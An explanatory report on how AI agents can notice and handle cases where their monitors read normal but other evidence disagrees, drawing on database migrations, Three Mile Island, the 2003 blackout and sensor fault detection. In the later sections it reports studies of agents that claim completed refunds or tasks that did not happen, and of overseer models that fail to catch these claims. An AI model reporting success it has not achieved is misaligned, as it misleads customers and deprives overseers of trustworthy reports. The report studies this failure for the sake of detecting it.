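# How an AI agent should act when its own monitors report no problem but other evidence disagrees

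## What an agent's monitors are and how other evidence can contradict them

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and choosing each step based on what the last one returned. Companies use agents to fix bugs, answer customers and move data between systems, often with nobody watching the work as it happens. The agent therefore has to check for itself whether anything is wrong. It does this using monitors, which are signals such as a tool's message that an operation succeeded, a green health check, a test of its own work, or a line in its instructions about where it is working. Sometimes every monitor reads normal but something else the agent has read suggests a fault. How the agent responds then matters most when it cannot undo its next step.

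In this report, "monitor" means only something that the agent itself reads. Writers on AI safety often use the word for a second system that watches an agent for misbehaviour. This report calls that watcher an "overseer", whether it is a person or a program.

### How an agent learns about the world

Today's agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a model can only produce text. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

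An agent works in a loop. Software around the model gives it a text that contains the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model writes a reply, which may contain a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, describes how the surrounding software intercepts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then reads the updated text and writes its next reply. According to *agent loop*, Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software, the loop ends at the first reply that contains no tool request. A quick question takes two or three rounds, while a complex job can involve dozens of tool calls.

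Everything the model has to go on is in that text, which engineers call the context window. OpenAI says the context window of Codex, its coding agent, holds files, prior messages, tool output and instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model as a function that takes a text x and produces a probability distribution over continuations y, written p(y | x), starting from scratch every time. If x contains the words "copy completed", those words affect the model's next step in the same way whether or not the copy completed.

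During long jobs, the context window can fill up. Anthropic's software then replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. A new session doesn't have even the summary. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers therefore let agents keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that it can write in one session and read in the next. If Monday's session writes "copy verified on Monday", Tuesday's session can use that note, but it won't have the evidence behind it unless Monday's session saved that too.

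*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, models the agent's position as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. The agent never sees the state of the world directly. It takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation. The survey adds a set of tools and an interface that fixes what each tool returns. For example, the records in a database are part of the state, and the message "copy completed" is an observation. The agent can receive that message whether the database has all the records or only half of them, so it can't tell which is true from the message alone.

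Anthropic advises that agents gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, from tool results or from running code. The term is loose, because a tool result is a program's report about the environment. An agent that doubts the report can call a second tool, which is often worth doing, but that result is also a program's report. An engineer who distrusts a gauge can walk over and look at the pipe. An agent can find a more reliable report, but it has no way to observe the environment directly.

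### Three kinds of monitor

An agent gets status signals from tools and systems, such as a weather lookup. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives an example in which the agent requests the weather in New York and gets back a temperature of 72°F, partly cloudy skies, and a field called isError set to false. The program that ran the lookup fills in that field. If it leaves the field out, the receiving software treats the call as successful, according to the Model Context Protocol reference for programmers. The standard also allows a tool to declare the format of its results, and the receiving software should check each result against that declaration. This check would catch a temperature that isn't a number but would miss one that is twenty degrees off.

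Some failures may not reach the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* separates tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which "the model never sees". A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error. The specification permits the software to pass protocol errors on to the model, so what an agent learns about a failure depends partly on whether a programmer chose to do that.

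A self-check is a test or judgement by the agent of its own work or situation. In a typical example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads and edits the code, runs the tests again, gets three passes and reports the bug fixed. Three passing tests are much better evidence than a message that the edit went through. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* has a written rule that an agent changing a web page should never report the change as complete because the edit succeeded. The agent should open the page, click the new button and take screenshots before and after. Still, a self-check covers only what the agent thought to test, and the agent that made any mistake also judges the result. Partly for that reason, Anthropic recommends a second agent for code review, since a reviewer with a fresh context is less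 biased.

Statements in an agent's instructions can describe its situation, such as "This is a test copy and no customer uses it" or, commonly for coding agents, "You have no network access." According to OpenAI, Codex on a user's own machine has no network access by default and can write only inside its workspace. Developers commonly put limits like these in an agent's instructions so that it can plan around them. Unlike a test or a health check, such a statement was written beforehand and doesn't measure anything when the agent reads it. If a user later turns on network access without updating the statement, the agent will still read that it is offline, and it might discover the error only when a web request returns a page.

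That page is contrary evidence, meaning an observation that is more likely if the monitor is wrong than if it is right. Contrary evidence need not be conclusive, so an agent can have some even when the monitor is correct.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor either reads normal or reports a fault, and there either is a fault or there is not. That gives four combinations.

| | There is no fault | There is a fault |
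|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads normal | Correct all-clear | Miss |
| Monitor reports a fault | False alarm | Correct alarm |

A miss is a monitor reading normal when there is a fault, and a false alarm is a monitor reporting a fault when there is none. The agent sees only the reading and has to infer whether there is a fault. For any given measurement, setting the monitor to go off more easily leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

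The problem here is the suspected miss, in which the monitor reads normal, other evidence disagrees, and the agent has to work out whether it is in the top left cell or the top right one. This is harder than responding to an alarm, which interrupts the work and gives the agent something specific to look into. In the Model Context Protocol example, when an agent tries to book a flight for a past date, the tool returns an error with today's date and an explanation that the departure must be in the future, so the agent can correct the request. Some alarms don't need an agent to respond. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, can restart a failing program itself. In an example from its guide *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*, it requests one address from a program every three seconds, and kills and restarts the program if a failure code comes back.

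When a monitor may have missed a problem, nothing prompts the agent to stop, so it carries on as usual. Contrary evidence isn't labelled as such, and may be just a number in the output of a command that the agent ran for another purpose. The agent also can't distrust every normal reading, since most are correct in ordinary use and a long job contains dozens. People have the same difficulty, and misleading instruments have contributed to serious accidents in aircraft and power stations, but a crew was present in those cases. By contrast, Anthropic describes agent work that starts on a schedule or an event "with no human in real time", and lists migrations (moves of code or data from one system to another) among the jobs that suit it.

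### A database copy that comes out too small

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database and then delete the old copy. The agent runs a copying tool, which reports success, and a health check on the new database, which passes. It then lists the databases to check a name and sees that the old one is 80 gigabytes and the new one is 60. It had expected them to be about the same size. The next step is the deletion, which the agent cannot reverse.

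The health check's green reading can be accurate and still have almost no bearing on whether the records arrived. If the database runs on PostgreSQL, the standard check is the *pg_isready* command, which returns 0 if the server accepts connections, 1 if it rejects them and 2 if there is no response. The command does not require a correct user name, password or database name. In July 2025 a user reported as a bug that it printed "accepting connections" for a user and a database that did not exist, and Champion (2025), in *BUG #19002*, replied that the manual explains this behaviour.

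The copying tool's report is more direct evidence on the question, but the tool can report success even when the copy is bad. PostgreSQL's *SQL Dump* describes a common method in which one program writes the database out as a long script of commands and another runs that script on the new server. By default, the second program continues after a command fails, which leaves a partially restored database. A copying tool that checked only whether the script had reached its end would still report success. The user can choose an all-or-nothing mode instead, but then even a minor error may undo hours of restoration.

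There is also a harmless explanation for the missing 20 gigabytes, which database administrators know well. When users update or delete rows, PostgreSQL can leave dead versions of those rows on disk, and a fresh copy built from a script does not include them. In 2017 an administrator named Jean Franco moved a database to a new server and saw it shrink from 81 gigabytes to 60. Franco had watched the whole process without seeing an error, and asked a mailing list what had gone wrong. Vitale (2017), in *pgdump and restore results in different sizes DB*, answered that the copy had removed wasted space and called this a "nice benefit" of the method. Jain and Sharma (2019), in *Change in db size*, discuss a database of about 55 gigabytes that came out at 47. Sharma asked how to confirm that the copy had worked. Jain guessed that dead space was the cause and suggested comparing the sizes of individual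 tables. Another participant added that the owner has to decide how much checking of the data itself is enough.

If Vitale was right, a check that flagged any difference in size would have given Franco a false alarm. The size gap in the agent's case is still contrary evidence if incomplete copies are more likely than complete ones to be this small. Its strength depends on how often copies fail and how much complete copies shrink, and the agent initially knows neither.

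The agent has to notice the conflict, weigh the evidence, act before the matter is settled, and report what it found. It fails to notice the conflict when it treats "60 GB" as routine output and proceeds to the deletion. It weighs the evidence badly when it relies heavily on a signal that never measured the thing in doubt, or settles on dead space as the explanation because that lets the work continue. When it acts, it may destroy the only complete set of records by deleting too soon, or never finish a migration because it halts at every oddity. Its report fails if it says that the migration is complete and all checks passed. The checks did pass, but the report omits the 60 GB figure, which would have led someone at the company to investigate.

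## How a monitor can read normal while something is failing

The health check in the database example passed without measuring whether the customer records had arrived. Engineers made this kind of mistake long before software agents existed. Official inquiries have traced some of these mistakes minute by minute, recording what the instruments measured and how people interpreted the readings that disagreed.

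### A light that showed the command

The reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania heated water kept under such high pressure that it could not boil. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve opened and let some steam and water out. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the plant's steam generators stopped. The water around the reactor heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Pressure fell, and the valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water kept pouring out through it.

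The control panel had a light for this valve, which the utility had added after the valve also stuck open in an incident a year earlier. But according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. It would have looked the same with the valve open or shut, so it gave the operators no evidence about whether the valve had closed.

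Other readings pointed to an open valve. Pressure in the cooling system fell, and the drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F. The plant's emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the control panel, where nobody at the front could see them.

The operators knew the pipe was hot and had two explanations. The pipe had often run hot before, because that valve or a neighbouring one leaked slightly. The valve had also just opened, as it was supposed to, which would have left some heat behind. Both explanations were reasonable at first, but the second got weaker with every minute because leftover heat fades.

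The operators also misjudged how much water the system held, because they relied on a gauge showing the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into that tank, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The operators had learned to keep the level within limits, and they worried that the plant was "going solid", meaning filling up completely. Emergency pumps had come on automatically and could add 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators mistakenly cut this to less than 100.

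The commission concluded that the operators, relying on the light, "did not heed other indications". Those indications were hard to pick out. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, said later that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms, and the printer that recorded them ran more than an hour behind.

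Water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve on the same line. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of what it held. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It also found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

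In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps there too. The reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the consequences were minor. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done. The crew at Three Mile Island therefore did not know that specialists had already worked out what its combination of readings meant.

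Software often reports success once it has carried out a command, whether or not the command had the intended effect. A tool that sends email typically reports success when a mail server accepts the message, though the message may still bounce. File commands can do more damage. Suppose an agent on a Linux machine wants to move 50 reports, one at a time, into a folder named "archive", but an earlier step failed to create the folder. The standard command for moving files treats a destination that doesn't exist as a new name, so the first report becomes a file named "archive". The second report then replaces the first, and each later report replaces the one before it. All 50 commands can finish without an error and leave only the last report. Each result is accurate, because the computer did carry out the command as written. If the agent had checked the destination after the first move, it would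 have found a file where it expected a folder.

### Silence taken for health

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The utility's control-room operators could not watch thousands of measurements at once, so they relied on software that sounded an alarm when a power line disconnected or a voltage left its normal range. When no alarm sounded, they assumed the network was fine.

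Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while handling one event. New data piled up and overflowed the space set aside for it, and no further alarms reached the control room. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, most of the system went on collecting correct data and even sending it to neighbouring companies. The operators could have paged through their screens and checked the lines by hand, but they had no reason to, because the alarm system lacked an alarm that could have told them it had failed.

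The operators still had the telephone. At 14:27 a high-voltage line between FirstEnergy and its neighbour American Electric Power (AEP) disconnected and reconnected itself. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it, and FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had seen nothing. At 14:51 they discussed the call among themselves, uneasy that they had no sign of the event, but let it drop. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no trouble or alarms, so there was no problem. This reasoning was circular, because the call was evidence that the alarms weren't working. A minute later AEP dismissed its own equipment's correct record of the event as a "fluke".

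By then another FirstEnergy line had touched a tree and disconnected (at 15:05), and one more followed at 15:32. More calls came in, including one from an operator at the Perry nuclear plant, who reported a spike on its main transformer and said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to agree that something was wrong, but thought it might be "somebody else's problem". They did not tell the computer staff until 15:42, when one of them said that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". That was 88 minutes after the last alarm by the Task Force's times, and more than 90 according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body.

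Whether the operators could have learned anything from the silence depends on how often a working system would have raised an alarm. If alarms arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, the probability of getting none in t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose, for illustration, that the average was one alarm an hour. A working system would then stay silent for 88 minutes about 23% of the time, so silence would be weak evidence of a fault. With four an hour, the figure is about 0.3%, and an operator who was keeping count should have become suspicious well before 15:42. But people seldom know the rate, and nothing prompts them to notice that alarms are overdue.

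Engineers work around this with a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working. Because the receiver knows when to expect each heartbeat, it can detect a failure even when the program has nothing else to report. If a program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the receiver raises an alarm after three are missed, it will detect a dead program in about 30 seconds. Raising the alarm after one missed heartbeat would be faster, but every brief network delay would then cause a false alarm.

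A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one machine. It counts down from a set value, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the timer restarts the machine or sounds an alarm. Engineers often build the timer as a separate circuit so that it keeps counting if the main processor freezes. With Kubernetes' probes, Kubernetes starts each check and the program has to respond.

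A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it is working. At 14:41 that afternoon, the FirstEnergy server running the alarm program failed. The system moved the program to a backup server in its stalled state, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too. At 15:08 the computer staff finished restarting the main server. The startup checks confirmed that the computer and every expected process were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. A heartbeat that meant "this process is running" would have passed as well. A better design sends a harmless test event through the system every minute and confirms that an alarm appears on the operators' screen. Even without that, the staff could have asked the control room whether any alarms were arriving, but they did not.

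FirstEnergy also had an overseer, the regional coordinator MISO, whose software estimated the state of the whole grid every five minutes. Around midday, an analyst there switched off the software's automatic schedule to track down an error, fixed it, but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40 that the software wasn't running and so couldn't report problems. Because of a further error, it was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

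An agent checking whether a service is healthy may search its log for the word "error" and find nothing. The search would also come back empty if the service had stopped writing to the log an hour ago, or if the log had moved. With one more command, the agent can check the time of the last entry, which roughly indicates whether the service is still writing to that log. Test results can have the same flaw, since some test programs also report 0 failures when they have found 0 tests to run.

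### A status page that needed the service it reported on

Amazon's S3 is a storage service that many websites and other Amazon products rely on. On the morning of February 28, 2017, an employee investigating a slow billing system mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended. S3 stopped serving requests in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Parts of it came back at 12:26 p.m., and it was fully working at 1:54 p.m.

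eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* describes customers' frustration that Amazon's public status page showed everything operating normally during the S3 outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that the console for updating the page depended on S3. From 9:37 to 11:37 a.m., staff could not change the status of any individual service, so they posted on Twitter and put a banner on the page.

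Amazon responded by running the console across several regions, so that a failure in one wouldn't disable it. That deals with the dependency the outage revealed, but the page also had a second weakness, because a status stayed green until somebody changed it. If each status had carried a timestamp and changed to "unknown" after ten minutes without confirmation, the page would have stopped misleading people fairly quickly, whatever had stopped the updates. This protection is useful because engineers often don't know about a dependency until it fails.

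FirstEnergy's control room had an older version of the same arrangement, paper charts on which computer-driven pens traced the load on the system and on important lines. When the computers failed that afternoon, the paper kept scrolling and each pen drew a straight line at the last value it had received. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat traces. Although the traces looked calm, they were a sign of a fault, because the load on a real power line is never perfectly steady.

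An agent can create a dependency like this without realising it. Suppose the agent moving the customer records investigates the missing 20 gigabytes by counting the customers in both databases. It has two connections, named "old" and "new", but a mistake in a settings file makes both lead to the old server. The counts match because both come from the old database. The agent now has a success message, a passing health check and an apparent comparison of the data, so it deletes the old database. It would have found the mistake if it had checked which server each connection led to. When several monitors share a cause of error, their agreement proves little. A later section quantifies this.

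### Valid replies with something missing

An agent can also be misled even when nothing has broken and all its tools are working as designed. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives AI agents access to scientific databases and software.

On ToolUniverse, an agent requests data by calling a wrapper, a small program that presents a database to agents in a standard form. The wrapper calls the database's API, its interface for other programs, and the API fetches the data. A scientist using the database's website doesn't go through the wrapper and often sees more. Singh and colleagues count a call as a silent failure when it appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the gap.

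To find candidates, Singh and colleagues had an AI agent compare the documentation, websites and interfaces of 63 databases and similar resources, and list places where these disagreed. Another agent then ran queries through ToolUniverse to trigger each suspected fault. The queries were ordinary scientific requests and did not ask the agent to look for a fault. If the first run showed the fault, four more followed, with different inputs where possible. Two of the researchers then repeated the checks by hand for 15 of the resources and confirmed failures in 91 of 198 test cases (46%). The test cases came from a search for likely faults, so this percentage doesn't measure how often scientific tools fail in general, and Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions aren't representative.

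The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, dropped the database's figures for how complete and how contaminated each genome is, so an agent could not tell a good genome from a poor one. EMDB, which holds structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries but returns at most 1,000 per search. Expression Atlas returned levels of gene activity without their units. For clinical trials with no published results, the ClinicalTrials.gov wrapper reported success and returned an empty list, whereas the website shows explicitly that there are no results. An agent reading that empty list can't tell whether the results don't exist or the lookup missed them.

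Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper. In a few, the data arrived intact but the agent misread it. For example, ChIP-Atlas scores its findings as −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures the risk that a finding is false. The agent took a score of 500 for a raw count, when it actually meant a q of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is overwhelming evidence.

The EMDB case shows why a failure often can't be blamed on a single layer. A limit of 1,000 entries does no harm to a person who knows about it. The wrapper passes on what it receives. The agent then describes the 1,000 entries as "the entries", as if the list were complete, so the user receives a false statement that no single component produced. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification and argue that auditors should test the whole chain from agent to database. They also found that the agent generally told the user about obvious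 failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

Any of the layers could have prevented the error. The API could have returned the total number of matches, the wrapper could have passed that number on, and the agent could have asked for more after receiving exactly 1,000 results. The Model Context Protocol's format check would probably have let the shortened list through. The audit ran its queries with Gemini 3.5 flash lite, a small model, and can't show how often agents would have caught these gaps with better prompting or stronger models.

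### Agents that report success after failing

The remaining monitor is the agent's own judgement that it has finished. When an agent writes "your refund has been processed", the customer and any later session of the agent that reads the message in the notes rely on it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often such messages are wrong.

The main data were 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One program plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and calls tools to change bookings or issue refunds. At the end, a script compares the state of the simulated system with what it should be. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in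 1,730.

Advani calls a failed run a false success if the agent's last message claims a completed action that did not take place. The study sorted 1,730 messages using lists of phrases. Words such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. If a message contained only claims, the run was a false success. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 runs that contained both kinds of phrase or neither. When 200 of the sorted runs were checked by hand, the human label matched the automatic one 91.5% of the time.

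The method has a weakness that the hand check only partly covers. The script fails a run if anything in the final state is wrong, while the phrase list matches only the wording of a claim. An agent that correctly refunds one item and forgets another could truthfully write that the refund has been processed and still count as a false success. This is a different mistake from inventing a refund, though the outcome for the customer is much the same because the message gives no hint that something is missing.

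False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline jobs and 48% in retail jobs. Because most runs succeeded, they were about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a message that the work is done, and it is still a high error rate when the work is a refund.

In the telecom jobs the share was 3% of failures, or 15 cases. The simulated customer there can also operate the phone and see whether it works, whereas in the other jobs only the agent can change anything. If the agent says the connection is back but the phone has no signal, the customer can object before the conversation ends. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one set of jobs with this arrangement, and that set differs from the others in other ways. The phrase list could also contribute to the difference, since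 many of its expressions are about refunds, bookings and cancellations, which suit an airline or a shop better than a phone repair. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the older cases, including Three Mile Island, where nobody in the control room could look at the valve.

False successes made up between 13% of failures, for GPT-5.2, and 79%, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. More reasoning improves a self-check only if the model uses some of it to get new evidence. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the false successes it mostly explained why the action should have worked and then moved on to informing the customer, without checking the system.

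A second set of runs avoids the problem of judging by phrases. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps for email, payments and music, the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the exact figure is weak evidence about agents today. Typically, the agents that wrongly reported success had looked up plenty of information but changed nothing. Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs in the data because they wrote "success" in all of their entries, more than 2,600 in total, including those for jobs they had failed. Their entries therefore had no connection with the result.

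Companies often have a second model, which this report calls an overseer, read the record of a run and judge whether the agent did the job. Advani tested five overseers on 295 tau2-bench runs and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that an overseer rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect overseer scores 1. The highest score, across all the overseers and instructions tried, was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. It scored 0.576 on the same question when it could see that message, and only 0.632 when given the full specification of the job with the list of expected actions.

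Advani's explanation is that the judges went by confident wording. The evidence comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge that looked only at the outcome should have rated them about the same and scored near 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they consistently rated the runs that admitted failure as worse. Wording can't fully explain these scores, though. When GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of honest failures in the style of a confident success, two of the judges changed their verdict in only 11 of 45 cases each. The judges were presumably also using other clues that were not very reliable.

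A much simpler program did better. It learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs go with false success, and scored 0.83 on jobs it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the program ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best judge. About half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The program also depends on the vocabulary of the business, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to review, and checking the state of the system directly where a mistake would be serious, for example by looking up whether a refund payment exists.

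## Noticing that two signals disagree

A missing payment plainly contradicts a message that a refund went through. Measurements are harder to compare because two working instruments rarely give exactly the same number, so engineers decide in advance how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

### How large a difference is too large

Suppose an aircraft's navigation software predicts an altitude of 1,000 m from the last known position and speed, but the barometer, which derives altitude from air pressure, reads 1,040 m. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, here 40 m. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the two figures usually differ. If the prediction's errors have a standard deviation of 6 m, the barometer's have one of 8 m, and the errors are independent, their variances add up to 36 + 64 = 100 m², so the residual has a standard deviation of 10 m.

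The usual test squares the residual r and divides it by its variance σ²:

D² = r² / σ² = 40² / 10² = 16

Squaring treats readings that are too high and too low alike, and dividing by the variance removes the units. If everything is working and the errors follow a normal distribution, D² follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 10.83 only 0.1% of the time. The software uses 10.83 as its limit, which corresponds to about 33 metres. Here D² is 16, so the software reports a disagreement.

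The same test works on several measurements at once. The U.S. Air Force Academy course text *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* combines them into a single number that weights each residual by its uncertainty and allows for correlations between residuals. The threshold rises with the number of measurements, from 6.63 for one satellite signal to 13.28 for four at a 1% false-alarm rate.

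The test gives the probability of a residual this large when nothing is wrong. The probability of a fault also depends on how common faults are, which the next section covers, so a result of 16 does not mean that a fault is 99.9% likely.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The table is based on three assumptions: the software runs the altitude test once a second, errors are independent from one second to the next, and a fault adds a constant error to the barometer reading.

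| Threshold for D² | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Chance that one reading misses a 20 m error | Chance that one reading misses a 40 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.63 (1%) | 36 an hour | 72% | 8% |
| 10.83 (0.1%) | 3.6 an hour | 90% | 24% |
| 23.93 (0.0001%) | 1 in about 280 hours | 99.8% | 81% |

No row is right for every purpose. A crew that heard thirty-six false alarms an hour would soon learn to ignore them, but the strictest setting misses most 40 m errors on any one reading. A designer can partly avoid this tradeoff by waiting to see whether the disagreement lasts, since real faults usually persist longer than chance errors.

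When a fault is growing, waiting lets the error get larger. In an exercise from the U.S. Air Force Academy, the measured distance to a GPS satellite drifts by 3 m every second, and the residual's standard deviation is 5 m. With a threshold of 8.83, the test detects the drift after about 5 seconds, when the error is nearly 15 m. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts the delay to 3.3 seconds but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to nearly 5%.

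A slower drift may never set off the test. Navigation software uses each measurement to make its next prediction, so a faulty sensor gradually pulls the prediction along with it and the residual stays small. The software also calculates its uncertainty by assuming every sensor works, so when one fails, the uncertainty doesn't grow and the wrong position it displays still looks precise.

One remedy is to add up D² over many readings. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Fault Detection*, a demonstration for the same course, does this because a test on single readings catches large faults at once but is poor at detecting slow ones. If the altitude example has a steady error of 10 m that the prediction doesn't follow, a single reading has about a 1% chance of exceeding 10.83. Over 30 readings, D² should add up to about 30 if nothing is wrong and about 60 with the error. The 0.1% threshold for that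 sum is 59.7, so the summed test catches the error about half the time. Another remedy is to run several estimates side by side, each leaving out one sensor, so that at least one stays free of the fault.

An agent can make the same mistake as the navigation software. If it copies 40 tables and judges each copy by the previous one, it may accept a shortfall that grows a little each time. It should compare each copy with its original.

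The agent moving customer records in the earlier example also has a residual, since it expected about 80 gigabytes and found 60. But it doesn't know σ, the usual spread in size among good copies. The databases in the two cases from the PostgreSQL mailing lists shrank by 26% and 15%, so a loss of 25% wouldn't stand out against them, though two cases are far too few to set a threshold. Counting rows is a much better test. If nobody is changing the data, a complete copy has exactly as many rows as the original, and a difference of even one row needs explaining.

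### Voting among several sensors

A designer can install a second sensor and compare the two, instead of predicting a value. If the readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison alone can't show which. With a third sensor, the system can use the middle reading. If three airspeed sensors read 270, 272 and 60 knots, the middle value is 270, which is almost certainly close to the truth, while the average would be about 201.

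This method, called mid-value selection, protects well against faults that affect one sensor at a time, but it fails when a shared cause makes two sensors wrong in the same way. If ice blocks two of the three probes and they read 60 and 62 while the third correctly reads 270, the middle value is 62, and the system discards the only good reading as an outlier. Ice also disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447, which a later section describes.

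GPS receivers use redundancy in a slightly different way. A receiver works out its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. Four measurements generally fit some position exactly, even if one of them is wrong, so they leave no residual to test. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can predict the fifth measurement from the other four and compare it with the actual one.

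If signals from five satellites conflict, a GPS receiver can't tell which satellite is at fault, because any four of them will fit together. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and check the remaining five against one another. Only the group without the faulty satellite should be consistent. *The Global Positioning System* (National Academies, 1995) says both results hold in principle. In practice, they also depend on where the satellites are in the sky.

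*Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, guidance for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the same numbers. A receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty one. A barometric altitude can replace one satellite in either case. The check matters because GPS satellite operators can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad transmission.

Receivers with this check have separate messages for "the satellites are inconsistent" and "there are too few satellites to check". In the second case the position may be accurate, but the pilot has no assurance of it. Many software tools don't make this distinction.

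The satellite check is only partly effective against repeated GPS signals, which can agree with one another and still give the wrong position. Maintenance crews use devices that repeat these signals, and the FAA warns that faulty or badly installed ones have disrupted the receivers of other aircraft. An air traffic controller who sees the aircraft somewhere unexpected may be the only person able to notice the error.

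All of these methods assume that a faulty component gives everyone the same wrong answer. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied components that may give different answers to different recipients. In their example, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order the commander sent.

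A commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second reports having been told "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which, because both cases produce the same two messages. The commander might be loyal, so the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

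A fourth participant solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order it received and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander sent different orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same set of orders and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 participants. The limit disappears if participants can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a lieutenant then cannot misreport the commander's order.

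Three sensors are enough for mid-value selection when one computer reads them all. Four components are needed when they have to agree among themselves and a faulty one can send the others different values. Lamport and colleagues point out that a shared wire doesn't prevent this, because a failing sensor can put out a signal halfway between 0 and 1, which some computers read as 0 and others as 1. Their method makes the computers use the same value, but that value can still be wrong, so an important measurement also needs several sensors.

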